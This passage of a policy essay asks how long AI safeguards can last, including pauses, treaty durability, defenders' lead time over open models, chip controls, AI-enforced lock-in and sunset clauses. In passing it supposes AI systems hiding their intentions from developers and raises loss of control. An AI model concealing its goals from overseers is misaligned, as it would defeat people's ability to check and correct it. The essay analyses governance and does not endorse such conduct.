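Restraint on edited babies has the longest record in the table. Its starting date is somewhat arbitrary, because many countries had banned the practice earlier. In December 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. The restraint covered only this use of the technology, and researchers could still edit embryos in the laboratory. Three years later He Jiankui announced the birth of twins, and a Chinese court eventually sent him to prison. His punishment may have discouraged imitators,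 but his case also shows that a small team can break a worldwide norm before outsiders find out. An AI halt might not survive a single breach, as a norm about babies can.

### Long enough for a pause?

Proposals for slowing AI call for a few months to several decades of safety work. The table gives the chance that an agreement would last that long if it failed at the same constant rate as past agreements.

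| Source of the failure rate | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical American treaty in Nyarko's study | 98% | 95% | 90% | 76% |
| Typical executive agreement in Nyarko's study | 93% | 79% | 63% | 31% |
| The five famous agreements between a few countries, by legal life | 86% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| The same five, by effective life | 82% | 52% | 27% | 4% |

The last two rows are closer to AI, but they rest on only five agreements, so the 60% chance of lasting ten years could reasonably be anywhere from about 30% to 85%. On this record, a three-year pause looks achievable if governments can agree to one. A ten-year pause has roughly even odds of lasting, and a single agreement would probably not hold for 50 years.

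A constant rate may also misrepresent when the danger comes. New START could expire only at the end of a term, in February 2021 or, after its single extension, in February 2026. Negotiators of a fixed-term AI agreement would need to start on its successor years before it ended. The bargaining over New START suggests how hard that can be when one side wants to include a third country.

### How AI differs

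AI changes much faster than most of the things these treaties control. Members of the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention normally meet about every five years to review their treaties. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit on computing power would be 243 times looser by the next review. An AI agreement would need people with authority to change its limits every few months, and few governments have ever granted an international body that authority.

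AI's civilian value would also make a halt harder to sustain. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces whom Rodgers and Williams interviewed, points out that several nuclear powers have stopped making plutonium for weapons without any formal agreement because they don't need more. Most armies could likewise manage without nerve gas. Companies, hospitals and armed forces, by contrast, are unlikely to lose interest in better AI, and the benefit of breaking a halt could grow as the technology improves.

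Software is also harder to get rid of than a weapon. In 2023 inspectors confirmed that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed the last of their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors could watch the chemicals being destroyed, and a member that wanted more would have to make them. They could never be as sure that every copy of an AI model was gone.

In other ways AI should be easier to control. A government can make mines or mustard gas in fairly ordinary factories, but not the most advanced AI chips. Enriched uranium is also hard to produce, which has helped keep the number of nuclear powers low. This advantage shrinks as companies sell more chips.

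Cheating on an AI ban could also kill the cheater, which gives any government that understands the danger a reason to comply. Japan could build extra battleships after 1936 without the ships themselves endangering it. But danger to the cheater may not deter every government. Soviet scientists prepared smallpox as a weapon even though an epidemic could have spread back to their own country.

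## How long does a lead for defenders last?

A new AI capability usually reaches a few companies first and then spreads. A lead for defenders is the time between a dangerous capability reaching careful actors, who test it and limit its use, and the same capability reaching everyone else. The lead protects people only if their defences are in place before it runs out. Current leads in AI last for months, whereas arms-control treaties have often lasted for decades.

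### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Better algorithms and cheaper chips keep making any given capability easier to match, so a government that wanted to keep one capability from terrorists forever would have to watch more people every year. Toner instead favors slowing the spread a little and using the time to prepare.

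Similarly, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) argues that restricting AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so society should reduce the harm it can expect once a capability has spread.

Suppose people see a capability coming *w* months before careful actors have it, the lead then lasts *L* months, and the defensive work takes *D* months. The defences are ready in time if

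*D* ≤ *w* + *L*.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer from both ends, by holding back open releases and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

With a six-month lead and no advance warning, defenders have enough time in the first example, where a new model finds a serious flaw in a company's software. A patch takes about two weeks, the average that Anthropic reported for such flaws in May 2026. Users then have about 45 days to install it before the details become public. The total is about two months, which leaves about four months of the lead.

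In the second example, the model finds a weakness in the encryption that most of the internet uses. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* that governments have set deadlines as late as 2035 for switching to newer methods. Anyone who took until 2035 to switch would be exposed for about eight and a half years after the lead ran out.

### How far behind is everyone else?

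Anyone can download an open-weight model, and skilled users can remove its safeguards. The time the best open models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a good guide to how long a lead lasts. Researchers usually measure it by giving both kinds of model the same tests and finding how much earlier a closed model first reached the open model's score.

Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag in days, and the forum post *how far behind are open models* separates public tests from private ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*,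 estimate the lag only for cybersecurity.

| Source | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Two leading open models on 3 December 2026 | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) and 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |
| *how far behind are open models* | 9 public tests | 4–6 months |
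| The same post | 8 private tests | 8–10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Public tests probably overstate how capable open models are, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The 8 to 10 months measured on private tests may be closer to the truth, though the gap may have narrowed since. The lead can also be longer than any of these figures if a company keeps a model to itself for months before releasing it.

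Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, also finds that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, since it is easier for open models to copy the leading models than to overtake them.

There are fewer direct measurements of China's lag. But Kimi and GLM-5.3, the model that did best in Barry's comparison, are both Chinese, so the figures for open models also give a rough idea of China's lag. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's figure for the gap with the American frontier. Unreleased models in either country could make the true gap larger or smaller.

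Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone could last about six months. That is still plausible, but it may now be too high if the best Chinese model is only three months behind. Chip controls could prolong the American lead, but they do little about models people have already downloaded.

### Why a developer can spend its lead only once

A developer that is ahead can slow down and work on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". If it is six months ahead and stops for six months, it has no lead left when it restarts. If it goes at half speed instead, its rivals take twelve months to catch up, but it still gains only six months of extra time. It could also pause for two months now and four later, but the total stays at six months unless it races to pull ahead again.

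A developer that pauses development, for example to do alignment research, uses up some of its lead and shortens the next adaptation buffer. If it is six months ahead and pauses for four, it will reach the next dangerous capability only two months before its rivals, so defenders will have two months to prepare instead of six. Keeping a finished model private doesn't use up the lead in this way, because the developer can keep building the next one.

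### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

The first big test of this idea came in cybersecurity. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that many companies would soon have similar models.

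Partners who could fix their own code used the time well, finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. In June Anthropic extended the project to more organisations (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*).

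Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By late May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Checking the model's findings was also slow. By October the model had flagged over 29,000 possible flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

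Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 since early September (VulnCheck, 2026, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*).

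The count of 217 is too low, though. *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026), a German analysis, points out that Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 flaws for which maintainers had published a fix, whether or not they had replied to the report, or about an eighth of the 5,087 reported. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard listed 421 fixes in early September, so maintainers had added about 200 in two months. Neither dashboard count includes flaws that partners fixed in their own products.

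Some of the reports also needed no fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that Poireault discusses, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. But even if half of the outstanding reports needed no fix, fixing the rest at the autumn's pace would take nearly two years.

The lead was much shorter than that. If open models trail by four to seven months in cybersecurity, as the UK institute found, they would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November. In Barry's comparison, published in mid-October, the best open model was level with the closed models of mid-March to mid-April, around when Mythos Preview appeared. Comparable models therefore probably became available to everyone in the autumn, or will soon if Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

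So far the results have not been disastrous. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, tracked 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding and knew of only two that attackers had used. This is only partly reassuring, because the flaws that nobody has reported or fixed are more worrying.

A longer lead would have helped the volunteers, but more people to check reports and write patches might have helped them sooner. Businesses using another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic reorganised its access programmes into three tiers in October, and that repair was still the bottleneck.

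### Weaknesses in encryption

Anthropic and OpenAI now face a harder version of the same problem. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The new "post-quantum" standards aren't affected, because they rely on different mathematics. The companies told the American government about the findings, restricted access to them and are keeping their methods secret.

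Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged an immediate move to post-quantum methods. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised organisations to assume that anything using two common families of encryption could be at risk. These families protect web traffic, online banking and card payments, according to Ma (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

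Nobody can be sure how long the weaknesses will stay secret. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended. If rivals are three to ten months behind, they could find the same weaknesses at about the time these two companies finish, and long before most other organisations have switched. The use of unreleased models may have lengthened the lead, but the companies made the discoveries "in recent months", so some of it has already passed. Switching also protects only messages sent afterwards. Anyone who has recorded earlier messages could still read them once the old encryption is broken.

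In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. She supports careful disclosure when defenders need time, but opposes slowing research because adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the subject. Her argument is supported by the fact that two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, though they haven't said whether the weaknesses were the same.

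Warning the public can shorten a lead, because rivals learn that there is something to find. It can also cause alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged during a week of seemingly mixed messages. But most organisations won't bring forward an expensive change unless they are told it is urgent, so complete secrecy would have wasted the lead.

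### Biology takes longer

A vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics, whereas a software company can copy a patch for almost nothing and send it to millions of machines overnight. The first Covid-19 vaccines won approval in record time, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. A lead of four to ten months would have run out before then. Roughly half the world's population had received a full course by the end of 2021.

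Defenders therefore have to prepare before they know which pathogen they face. Toner suggests measures such as stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring outbreaks better and developing drugs that work against many viruses, though she stresses that she isn't an expert in biosecurity. Governments could fill a warehouse with masks during a typical lead, but developing new drugs usually takes years.

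The buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens may already be over. Toner thought in 2025 that it had begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. Even if open models were ten months behind, they would have reached a similar level by early 2026. No attack with a pathogen made this way is publicly known, perhaps because making a weapon still takes laboratory skills that a model can't supply. But Barnett and Scher have good reason to single out biology when they doubt that defenders can keep up.

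### What happens when both sides invest more?

Better AI helps attackers as well as defenders. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that in several kinds of conflict, when both sides increase their efforts together, the growth favours attackers at first and defenders later. When armies are small, for example, the defenders can't guard a whole border, so extra troops on both sides mainly help an invader exploit the gaps. Once the defenders have enough troops to cover the border, further growth mostly helps them.

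The search for software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same share of them independently. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers can use only the flaws that they found and defenders missed. The last column shows what happens if defenders fix only one in eight of the flaws they find, roughly the share of reported flaws that open-source maintainers had fixed by November.

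| Share that each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix one in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 99 |
| 50% | 250 | 469 |
| 90% | 90 | 799 |
| 99% | 10 | 867 |

If repairs keep up with discoveries, the danger peaks when each side finds half the flaws and then almost disappears; otherwise, it keeps growing. The favorable later stage that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe depends on defenders getting better at repair as well as search, which open-source projects had not done by November.

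The example assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar models, they may find many of the same flaws, which makes each repair more valuable. The example also assumes a fixed number of flaws, but programmers write new code every day. Defenders would have to check that code before release to keep the number of flaws from growing again.

### When does a temporary lead become a lasting advantage?

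The advantage can last if defenders don't have to repeat the work they did during the lead. A repaired flaw stays repaired, and a bank that has replaced its encryption no longer has to worry about weaknesses in the old kind. Anthropic hopes important software will eventually be much safer than it was before AI could search it for flaws.

Few such gains are completely permanent, however. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on certain schemes in one of the main families of post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser says the attack would need a quantum computer and astronomical resources to threaten systems in use today. But defenders may one day have to replace parts of the new encryption too.

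Defenders can also stay ahead by getting each new generation of AI first. Toner thinks using the newest models to defend against older ones can work to some extent. But defenders must also complete each round of work as fast as new generations arrive, or they will eventually lose their lead. Suppose they get each generation six months before attackers do, each requires five months of work, and a new one arrives every four months. They finish the first two rounds by the time attackers get the same models, but they finish the third a month late, the fourth two months late, and each later round another month behind.

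Defenders can also lose their lead without warning. Toner notes that a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no buffer. If AI advanced fast enough to create several new threats at once, along with economic and political upheaval, she wouldn't like humanity's chances.

Toner limits her argument to misuse and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against loss of control. Careful actors have a lead over terrorists because they get the best systems first, but if the best system is itself the danger, they are also exposed to it first.

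## Which safeguards strengthen with time, and which weaken?

If defenders finish each round of repairs late, they fall further behind with every new AI model, so their protection weakens over time. Some other safeguards get stronger, and assuming a constant failure rate leaves out this difference, which matters a great deal for safeguards that must last decades.

To let the failure rate change with age, suppose the accumulated failure risk after *t* years is 0.05 × *t*^*k*. The chance that the safeguard has not failed by then is e^(−0.05*t*^*k*). If *k* is 1, the failure rate stays at 5% a year. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the safeguard ages, and if *k* is above 1, it rises. The chance of failing within the first year is about 5% in every case.

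| *k* | Yearly failure rate at year 1 | At year 25 | Chance of lasting 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 85% | 78% | 70% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 61% | 29% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 7.5% | 37.5% | 21% | 0.2% | Almost none |

A safeguard's age also affects its chance of surviving differently in each row. A safeguard that has already lasted 25 years has a 96% chance of lasting ten more if *k* is 0.5, and a 2% chance if *k* is 1.5. But even when *k* is 0.5, the accumulated risk grows without limit, and half of such safeguards would fail within about 190 years.

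The failure rate of a group of safeguards can fall over time even if none of them gets stronger, because the weak ones tend to fail first. Suppose half of all agreements are solid and fail at 1% a year, while the other half are fragile and fail at 20%. In the first year, 10.5% fail. Ten years later, most of the fragile agreements have failed and the group's failure rate is only 3%, although no agreement has become stronger. Showing that a safeguard strengthens therefore requires identifying what makes it harder to break.

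### How a rule changes the conditions it depends on

*A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) offers a way to tell whether a rule will strengthen or weaken with time. It covers rules that hold because everyone does best by following them as long as others do, like cooperation in the repeated games that economists study. Following such a rule slowly changes other things, such as people's wealth, the strength of each faction and people's loyalties. The rule is self-reinforcing if those changes allow it to hold in a wider range of circumstances, and self-undermining if they narrow that range.

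The main example compares two medieval trading cities. In Genoa, from about 1096, the leading clans shared power because each was strong enough to deter the others from seizing the city. Peace made Genoa rich, which made it more worth seizing. The clans bought and fortified land, built networks of clients and taught their members to avenge insults. From 1154 the threat of conquest by the Holy Roman Emperor kept them together. When civil wars in Germany distracted him in 1164, Genoa fell into a long civil war, even though the clans had kept the peace without an outside threat before 1154.

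Venice's clans had also fought for control, but they settled on rules that made fighting less useful. The city shared the profits of government among all the important clans. It chose its ruler, the doge, through a long series of committees, many of them picked by lot. No family could have more than one member on each committee. Clans therefore had little to gain from arming themselves, so they slowly mattered less and the rules became easier to keep.

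An AI halt could strengthen or weaken with time. If each country keeps its chips and researchers ready in case the other breaks the agreement, both are in Genoa's position, and every year of preparation makes a crisis more dangerous. If the agreement removes the chips and gives each country a dependable share of the benefits of safe AI, each has less reason to prepare for the other to break it.

Greif and Laitin also explain why people may not notice a rule weakening. Most people keep following a rule because they can't see all the relevant conditions, have limited attention and expect others to keep following it too. The rule keeps working until some shock reveals that it no longer suits anybody, and then it collapses quickly. Good compliance is therefore poor evidence that an AI agreement is still strong. Inspectors would learn more by tracking how long a breakout would take and how many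 groups could attempt one.

The theory is better at explaining the past than at predicting. Greif and Laitin knew how Genoa and Venice had turned out before they decided which changes mattered, and two cities are too few to show how often a rule strengthens itself.

### How the Montreal Protocol gained strength

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best modern example of a restraint that strengthened over time. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight, and that the treaty's design made a large difference.

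The Montreal Protocol's trade rules contributed much to its success. Under *Article 4*, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), members had to ban imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. The treaty also provided for a ban on importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Members could exempt a country that hadn't joined if it proved it was obeying the limits.

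Suppose staying out saves a country $30 million a year, and losing this trade with every other country would cost it $100 million. If the loss is proportional to the members' share of the market, staying out no longer saves money once members hold 30% of it. Each new member raises the cost for those still outside. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the shrinking market eventually all but forced the remaining countries to join. Barrett notes that the threat of trade bans was enough, so members never had to impose them.

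The treaty also gave companies and countries reasons to support it. The companies that made the old chemicals were the best placed to make the replacements, and the treaty guaranteed them a growing market. Poor countries got more time to comply, and rich countries paid the poor countries' costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. India, which had planned to expand its use of the chemicals, resisted at first. Every country has now ratified the treaty, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

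An AI coalition could copy some of this by selling chips, computing time and approved AI systems only to members. A country outside the coalition would then fall behind in medicine and industry as well as in the forbidden research. The threat of exclusion would be strongest while members control the chip supply, so starting early would be better.

But the comparison is weaker in two ways. A refrigerator with a replacement chemical still keeps food cold, whereas narrow AI tools can't do everything that a superintelligence might. The ozone layer could also recover despite some cheating and late joiners, which only slowed the process. Barrett doubts that trade threats would work as well for climate change, because harsher punishments are less believable and countries may retaliate against rules they consider unfair. Both problems would probably be worse for AI.

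### What else can strengthen a restraint?

Rules create groups that depend on them. Greif and Laitin cite Paul Pierson's finding that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher struggled to cut welfare programmes because so many people relied on them. They add that public pensions help people live longer and reduce the need to have children for support in old age. Pensions therefore increase the number of old voters who defend them, even as they become harder to pay for. Inspectors, licensed companies and workers whose jobs it protects would similarly depend on an AI halt. These groups could keep a halt going through a change of government, though they might also defend it after the danger had passed.

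Habit can also help a safeguard last. In 1991 the American and Soviet leaders each promised to withdraw many of their short-range nuclear weapons. *The Irreversibility Paradox* reports that these promises lasted for many years without a treaty or inspections, but didn't restrain Russia once it began expanding its arsenal. A norm is most reliable when few people want what it forbids, but many people want better AI.

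Verification can improve with practice, as inspectors learn what normal activity looks like and engineers develop better instruments, but it can also lapse. Many of the INF Treaty's inspection rules expired ten years after the last missiles were destroyed, although the treaty continued. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's nuclear bases during the Covid-19 pandemic and didn't resume before New START expired.

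Skills fade when nobody uses them. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, production took years to restore. The Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that there were few records and most of the experts had gone. Chipmaking depends on such practical knowledge, so a chip factory that had been closed for twenty years would be very hard to restart. Knowledge of AI algorithms is less likely to be lost, because the important ones are in published papers and in code that anyone can copy. Dismantling factories would therefore strengthen a halt much more than dispersing researchers would.

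### What wears a restraint down?

A successful safeguard removes the evidence that people need it, which can make them complacent. The ozone layer isn't expected to recover fully over Antarctica until about 2066, nearly eighty years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Yet Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the recovery. Complacency is only one possible cause of this loss. The treaty still allows factories to use some ozone-destroying chemicals as raw materials, and the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that more of these chemicals are escaping than scientists expected. These emissions and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

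People can measure ozone, but they can't measure a catastrophe that an AI halt prevented. Safely demonstrating to each new generation of officials how dangerous models behave might keep the danger from being forgotten as quickly.

Staff turnover speeds up forgetting. If a tenth of an agency's staff leave each year, about a third of the original staff remain after ten years and 7% after twenty-five. Their replacements may carry out inspections without understanding the purpose. Leaders change faster still, and *The Irreversibility Paradox* stresses how much the INF Treaty depended on the personal commitment of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Successors who did not make the agreement can abandon it without admitting a mistake.

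Falling computing costs weaken a halt even if everyone remembers its purpose. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett at MIRI) pointed out in 2023 that the price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, if a worldwide ban made chips eleven times as expensive, the price would return to its old level after about three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years. A ban that also stopped chip research would stay effective longer, though better algorithms would still weaken it.

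Unused chips and ideas would add to the temptation to break the halt. Greif and Laitin's account of Genoa suggests that the most dangerous time is when an outside pressure disappears after years of accumulation. For AI, that could happen when a frightening series of accidents ends, or when a government that had enforced the halt falls.

### How do the four safeguards compare?

| Safeguard | Main effect of time | Evidence | What could reverse it |
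|---|---|---|---|
| Capability plateau | Uncertain, but probably weakens as chips, data and untried ideas accumulate | Earlier slumps ended after roughly 6 to 20 years, with help from technology made for other purposes | Governments use the stall to agree on limits while those limits cost little |
| Coordination regime | Weakens by default as the prize grows and more groups can cheat | Nuclear agreements between rivals ended as conditions changed, but the Montreal Protocol became stronger | Members share safe AI and reduce their stock of chips |
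| Control of chips | Weakens as rivals build their own supply and old chips remain in use | China still makes less than a twentieth of Nvidia's output, but its industry is growing | Rival chipmakers come under joint control, and production falls |
| Lead for defenders | Weakens with each new model if repairs are slow | Open models trail by months, while most reported flaws in open-source software remain unfixed | Defenders fund repairs in advance and choose defences that last |

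These are judgements about direction. There are far too few cases to estimate *k* for any of the four.

None of these safeguards clearly strengthens if left alone. A coordination regime has the best chance of getting stronger, because its members can change who benefits by rewriting the rules, which isn't possible with a plateau. Chip control is strongest at the beginning, so governments get more from it by using the early years to build an agreement than by trying to hold the supply chain alone for decades.

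### Could restraint last too long?

Matthew Barnett has the opposite worry. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that delay by more than ten years the spread of AI that could cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. The restrictions would have no fixed end date, but he didn't assume they would last forever.

Barnett described three ways this could happen. Governments could ban the technology outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could extend a temporary ban, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month halt at its oldest reactors became part of a complete exit from nuclear power. Or they could regulate so strictly that a ban became unnecessary. Companies can legally build nuclear plants in the United States, but nuclear capacity there has barely changed since 1990, which he attributes partly to regulators who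 could keep adding requirements.

He expected an AI pause to be especially hard to lift. If developers had to prove that a system wasn't hiding its intentions, they might fail for decades. The longer the pause lasted, the larger the jump in capability people would fear when it ended, which would give them another reason to extend it.

The nuclear examples support him less than they seem to. Germany could replace its reactors with coal, gas, wind and imported electricity, and it had a large anti-nuclear movement long before Fukushima. Cheap gas and cost overruns also held back American plants. Other countries kept building reactors. Each country could restrict nuclear power without the cooperation of others, whereas an AI ban in one country would face pressure from every rival. A national ban could last for decades, with all its drawbacks, and still fail to protect the world.

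Barnett thought that a worldwide ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, because any country that broke it could become immensely rich. He compared the problem to tax havens, which persist even though most governments would like to get rid of them. One reader replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule, so pushing for a pause raises the risk of totalitarianism very little. Barnett answered that this was still a reason not to aim for an indefinite pause.

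Another reader suggested that AI could become taboo, as eugenics did. Barnett conceded that a taboo might halt AI for many decades without a world government, but he thought it unlikely because well-funded companies already want to build AI, ordinary people don't find software disgusting, and the chips used for AI also run video games. A single rich defector could also train a system once and copy it.

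David Manheim objected that supporters of a pause didn't want to stop everything. Research would continue, and regulators would allow each kind of system once experts could show it was safe. He also argued that governments need to build the means to stop AI before they know whether they will have to use it. If regulators can approve systems one kind at a time, the most dangerous ones could stay restricted for a long time while work on others progressed steadily, so keeping the restriction too long would do less harm.

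No major AI power had imposed such a restriction by December 2026, so Barnett's estimate remains untested. It seems to conflict with the record of treaties between rivals, most of which ended sooner than their makers hoped. Both could be right if many pauses would collapse within a few years, while the few that survived long enough to build agencies, habits and supporters might be very difficult to end.

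### Rules that AI enforces

Advanced AI could make a rule last far longer than any human institution. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions drift from their original purpose because founders die, successors want different things, people disagree about what the rules meant, and insiders seize power.

AI systems could remove each of these causes. A computer can store an exact copy of an AI's goals and correct errors in the copy indefinitely. If a new situation made a rule ambiguous, the institution could restart a copy of the original AI and ask it to decide. Many copies could check one another for faults, and AI police and soldiers wouldn't retire or change their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution with enough power to defend itself could pursue the same aims for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

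In the formula, its failure rate would start very low and stay there. Such an institution would need aligned AI first, like the AI leviathan that Convergence Analysis describes, so a halt on advanced AI can't rely on it from the start. The temptation to enforce a halt this way would come later, when somebody had one trustworthy system and wanted it to prevent all others.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence among the developments that could lock in humanity's course, and considers them fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes. Its author isn't very confident that lock-in will follow.

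A permanent rule is dangerous because the people who write it may be wrong. A mistake lasts twenty years on average if people repeal bad rules at a rate of 5% a year, and a million years if the rate is one in a million a year. A permanent ban might deny people cures or leave them unable to respond to another threat. It could also protect whoever was in power when it began. These dangers are a reason to let people overrule the enforcer, even though somebody might misuse the override.

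### Sunset and renewal clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless people renew it. It seems a natural compromise because it keeps a forgotten emergency measure from becoming permanent and forces governments to re-examine the evidence.

However, it also means that the safeguard ends if nobody acts to renew it. Suppose an AI agreement has five-year terms, and each renewal has a 20% chance of ending in deadlock. The agreement would have only a 41% chance of getting through the four renewals it needs to last 25 years. If it instead continued unless its members voted to end it, a deadlock would leave it in force. Deadlocks could then prolong the agreement after AI became safe, but if each five-year review had the same independent 20% chance of deadlock, the extra delay would average only 15 months.

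In practice the deadlocks might not be independent. A government or industry that benefited from the ban could block every vote to end it, as Barnett and Bostrom fear. One answer is to let the agreement continue automatically for, say, its first thirty years, and require a vote to renew it after that.

Short terms also encourage people to prepare for a safeguard to expire. Barrett criticises the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for setting five-year targets when a coal plant lasts 40 or 50 years, and contrasts these targets with the permanent cuts in the Montreal Protocol. Investors who expected an AI limit to lapse in five years would store their chips rather than scrap them, so the temptation to break the limit would grow faster.

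An agreement could let powers to search homes or watch researchers expire every few years unless renewed, because governments may abuse them, while keeping its limits on chips and training runs. If it did end those limits, it could loosen them in steps. A cap on training compute that rose tenfold a year would take three years to go from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, which would give inspectors time to see what the new models could do and governments a chance to restore the cap.
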